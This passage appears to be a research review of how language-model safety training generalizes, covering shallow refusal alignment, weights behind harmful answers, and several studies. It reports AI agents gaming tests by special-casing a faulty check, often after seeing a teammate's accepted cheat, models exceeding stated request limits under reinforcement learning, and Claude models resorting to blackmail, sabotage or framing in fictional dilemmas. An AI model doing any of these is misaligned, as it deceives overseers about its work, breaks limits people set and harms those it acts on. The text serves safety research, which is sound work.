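This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the two models agree completely. If the only possible openings were a refusal and a compliant one, and the chat model gave the refusal a probability of 0.9 while the base model gave it 0.1, the divergence would be about 1.8. Qi and colleagues found much higher values at the first few tokens than at later ones. They call this shallow alignment, where depth refers to position in the answer, not to the model's layers.

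The opening of an answer has so much influence because a refusal, once begun, tends to continue. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught these models to continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve much of its effect by making the opening more likely. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around trained refusals, as one would expect if refusing depends heavily on the first few words.

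Qi and colleagues blame the training data, which rarely shows an answer that begins badly and then turns into a refusal. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) add in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that the learning signal weakens at later tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, they measured a divergence of about 1.8 near the start of an answer and 0.5 further on.

Some of this decline may have little to do with safety. Bach and colleagues also counted the tokens that the base model favored more than the chat model did. Over the course of the answer, the count fell from 45 to 35 on harmful requests and from 30 to 25 on harmless ones, and most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting or common words. Two models given the same long passage also tend to predict the same next word because the passage leaves fewer options.

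Other training methods can affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training in stages suppressed unsafe text at nearly every position. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average suppression in three models was 9.0, compared with 3.3 after standard DPO. Qi and colleagues also extended the effect of safety training further into the answer, by training on answers that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal.

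Even a model with shallow alignment may still represent harm internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply partway through a harmful answer. A simple classifier could tell from the model's state at those tokens that the answer was harmful, and detection became easier as the answer grew longer. The state at the last ordinary token gave a much weaker signal. Zhao and colleagues found that broad trained-in behavior depends on the same start-of-reply tokens. The information a model would need to stop a harmful answer can therefore be available at these tokens, which don't normally appear partway through a reply.

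### The weights that produce harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, report a deeper change. They collected harmful answers from chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights and estimated how much the loss $L$ on those answers would rise if they set a given weight $W$ to zero:

$$L(0) - L(W) \approx -W\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

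Deleting a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 would raise the loss by an estimated 0.1, so the weight helps produce the answer. The researchers deleted the weights that helped most, except those also needed for ordinary tasks.

Deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in the smallest model, sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers prevented the model from refusing. Most other abilities survived, though the models followed instructions less well and refused some harmless requests. Weights identified from malware requests also mattered for hate speech and physical harm, after the researchers removed requests that mixed the categories. The models could still recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them.

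The separation between harmful and ordinary abilities seems to come from safety training. Deleting the weights behind harmful answers did more damage to other abilities in models that had only been pretrained than in safety-trained ones. As with OLMo-2, the released training stages of OLMo-3-7B show when this changes. Up to and including supervised fine-tuning, the deletions worked mainly by making the model refuse. From preference training onward, they also impaired harmful answers when the model couldn't refuse.

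Orgad and colleagues concede that they can't fully distinguish the effect of safety training from that of additional training in general. But Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, showed no such separation once they disabled its refusals.

This is compatible with the detour in GPT2-medium, since the ability to produce harmful text survived in both cases. But it means preference training can affect more than the opening words. Refusal is also separate from harmful generation, because disabling either one left the other largely intact.

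The same weights don't account for every kind of bad behavior. Deleting them before fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice didn't prevent emergent misalignment. Deleting a different small set did reduce it, and in most cases a set found with one kind of advice also worked for another. The models still learned to give the narrow bad advice, which Nadaf's intervention had also blocked. Training that makes a model less able to comply with harmful requests may therefore do little about emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues tested only emergent misalignment caused by fine-tuning, not by a prompt.

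*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) describes a rough sequence, based on experiments that intervene on parts of the model. Early layers detect harm in the prompt, MLPs in late layers pass on a signal of that harm, and a few neurons in the last layer act as a gate between answering and refusing.

### How shared parts could help or hurt

Suppose harmful examples in a prompt strengthen a persona direction, and safety training made later layers produce a refusal in response to it. The training would then constrain the prompted behavior even if developers had never trained on such a prompt. But the examples might work through a lookup circuit like the one Gao and Gao traced, which copies labels from earlier in the text. Training that changed only the response to the persona direction would not constrain behavior produced this way.

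A shared route also lets the prompt act on whatever the training changed. The toxic units in GPT2-medium can illustrate this, although Lee and colleagues didn't test prompts with examples. Let $\delta$ be the offset that training adds to the residual stream, and suppose each of $N$ examples adds a vector $u$. A unit with key $k$ then fires when

$$k\cdot(x + \delta + Nu) > 0$$

If $k\cdot x = 2$, $k\cdot\delta = -3$ and $k\cdot u = 0.5$, the total without examples is −1, so the unit does not fire. Three examples add 1.5, which raises the total to 0.5, so the unit fires even though the offset is still there.

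Training could prevent this by erasing the unit's value vector, or by changing earlier layers so that examples no longer push the residual stream toward the key. In Arora and colleagues' curves for Llama 3.1 8B, tuning mainly changed the starting odds, which suggests that it acted more like the offset.

An offset still gives some protection, whereas the same training would give none if the examples used other units. But shared parts also mean that one narrow prompt can undo a broad safeguard. If a single direction influences advice on every subject, examples of bad advice about cars could also make medical advice worse, whereas with a separate route for each subject they would affect only answers about cars. Judging by behavior alone, Afonin and colleagues' results look more like the effect of a single direction.

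Separate routes can also converge before the output, so a gate in the model's later layers, or a strong tendency to begin with an apology, could stop a harmful answer whichever attention heads produced it. But this works only if the model detects that something is wrong. When an AI agent cheats on a programming task, the request is harmless and the agent's first steps may look just like honest work, so a trained habit of refusing harmful requests would offer little protection.

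### Cheating spread by shared records

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how agents behave when they can see that others have cheated. Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run tests on its code, but one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions prohibited writing code for particular test inputs and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

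Agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record that labeled each submission "accepted" if its code passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents wrote their own code each time instead of pasting the teammate's.

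That comparison exaggerates the effect of the example, because cheating may be more likely on some problems than others, which would account for both the first cheat and the later ones. Teams were also told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid told single agents the same thing and gave them an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated. Comparing planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats gives a fairer measure. The last column shows the effect of the first cheat in log-odds.

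| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats | Rise in log-odds from the first cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | 3.4 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | 4.1 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 1.9 |

A single cheat had the largest effect on gpt-4.1, the model that cheated least with an empty record, so a low starting rate did not guarantee that a model would resist the example. Two more cheats added only 0.9 to gpt-4.1's log-odds of cheating and 0.4 to those of gpt-5.6-terra, so each additional example again had less effect.

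Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record showed an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this, but mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

The result also doesn't show whether Claude resisted because it started with very low odds or because it gave the example no weight. Zero cases out of 84 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%, or log-odds of −3.3. If one accepted cheat raised Claude's log-odds by 4.1, as it did for gpt-4.1, a starting rate of 0.06% would be low enough to produce this result. Records with many more accepted cheats could help to distinguish these explanations.

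#### Permission or method

An accepted cheat could influence an agent by showing that cheating is allowed or by showing how to do it. Vaid finds evidence for both. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when a line added to the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, though the code shown was the same. Cheating also persisted in another experiment, where an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

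Only one of the measurements was of a model's internals. In Llama-3.1-8B, Vaid found a direction that distinguished prompts that said cheating was permitted from prompts that didn't. On a scale where 0 is the average for working alone and 1 is the average for explicit permission, a record with an accepted cheat scored 0.49. The same cheat without labels scored 0.35, and the two confidence intervals overlapped. The accepted record seems to resemble permission internally, but Vaid didn't report changing this direction to see whether cheating would fall. Llama-3.1-8B is also far weaker than the models in the main experiments.

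Warnings from honest teammates worked in some conditions. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record left the earlier cheat unlabeled, but 82% cheated when the record labeled it accepted. Short instructions to put safety first also helped some models in Afonin and colleagues' tests. Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and examples rely on largely different attention heads, so the written rule and the teammate's cheat may influence an agent through partly separate routes. Vaid's experiments can't confirm this, because a single shared route could produce the same rates.

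#### How long the habit lasts

Cheating carried over to new problems, but mostly within the same conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the record for a first problem cheated on a second problem, whose record was empty, in 70% of cases. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

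Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each saw the unlabeled work of six neighbors. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

We would expect this from in-context learning, because the weights never changed and the habit could last only as long as something in the agent's context sustained it. In the single conversation, that context included the accepted cheat and usually the agent's own cheating. Safety tests on single agents with clean prompts could miss such behavior completely, and so could safety training that uses only clean prompts.

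### Training a model to respect limits in its prompt

Safety training can also change how a model uses the information in its prompt. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B on tasks where the model could do better by breaking a stated rule. In one task, the model had to complete computing jobs and was allowed to send requests to an external service, up to a limit given in the prompt. It could get more work done by exceeding the limit.

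One copy of the model received a reward for work alone, and another lost one point whenever it broke a rule. A penalty $\lambda$ makes obedience the better strategy when

$$\lambda > V_{\text{violating}} - V_{\text{compliant}}$$

where the two values are the best rewards available with and without a violation. If these are 1.0 and 0.7, any penalty above 0.3 is enough in principle, though the model still has to discover an obedient way of doing the job. Shen tested both copies on pairs of tasks that differed only in how much the prompt allowed.

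| Result | Original model | Reward for work only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limit: profitable violations | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Strict limit: task done without violations | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Higher limit: lawful use of the extra allowance | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |

In the last row, the model usually made more requests when the prompt allowed more, which is evidence that the penalty had not simply reduced requests across the board. The penalty had evidently made the stated limit influence the model's behavior more, while rewarding work alone had made it influence behavior less. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations, a model trained for long enough broke the limit profitably in 97.9% of attempts.

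Some of the penalty's effect carried over to different tasks. Shen trained two copies of the model only on repairing software and reporting test results, then tested them on allocating resources. The copy trained for reward alone committed profitable violations in 28 of 62 attempts (45.2%), compared with 17 of 62 (27.4%) for the copy trained with the penalty. The difference is moderate and the sample is small. The test also compared only the two trained copies, so it doesn't show how far either had moved from the original model.

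Transfer in the other direction was stronger. Copies trained on resource tasks had to release a product whose approval rules changed partway through the task. They finished without a violation in 53.1% of attempts after training for reward alone and in 89.1% after training with the penalty.

These results are encouraging for limits that a prompt states openly. Shen didn't add examples of other agents breaking the limits, so it is unclear whether the trained caution would persist given a record like Vaid's. The evidence is also purely behavioral, so the model might have learned either one general representation of "not permitted" that many tasks share or several habits that happened to help on the new tasks.

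### Why some training carries further

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared how well different kinds of safety training worked in unfamiliar situations. The tests put Claude models, acting as agents, in fictional dilemmas where they could pursue their goals through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

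The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated better answers by adding instructions about ethics or honesty to the system prompt, and trained the model on those answers without the instructions. The best version lowered the rate to about 3%. This method turns a prompted behavior into a trained one, much as *IA2* did with examples, although here the model trained on text rather than on its own activations.

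Data that looked quite different from the test did better still. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. With 3 million tokens of this data, the model did as well on the test as with 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, which had reduced the rate to about 1%, and it did better in a broader audit of its behavior. The quality of the advice was critical. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

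Kutasov and colleagues think the original failures came from gaps in what safety training covered. For Claude 4, that training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. When given a dramatic scenario and tools, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a story and behaved like the AIs in its pretraining data. It misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits Zhao and colleagues' proposal that training attaches behavior to a persona, and that a prompt can move a model away from that persona.

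Two further results support this explanation. Training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety-training chats also helped, even though the model had no use for the tools.

The researchers say they can't fully explain why these methods work. Training on advice might have changed a representation of the assistant's character that the model uses in both chats and agent tasks. It might also have taught the model to write out its options and the ethical objections to them before acting, as one of their sample answers does. That text would then influence what the model does next because it is part of the context. In that case, training would affect behavior in unfamiliar situations partly through in-context learning, and a prompt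 that discouraged written reasoning might weaken the training's protective effect.

Other researchers have also found that safety training can carry over to new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large.

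Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a less favorable view from inside Anthropic: alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is an overall judgment, not the result of one experiment, but it is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, whose own training on near-copies of the test produced a model that passed the test but did less well in the wider audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on such data, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in less familiar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

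Developers currently test a model in new situations to find out which kind of training they have, but they can't test every prompt. Partly for this reason, and partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, Lindsey's team is working on monitors that read a model's activations.
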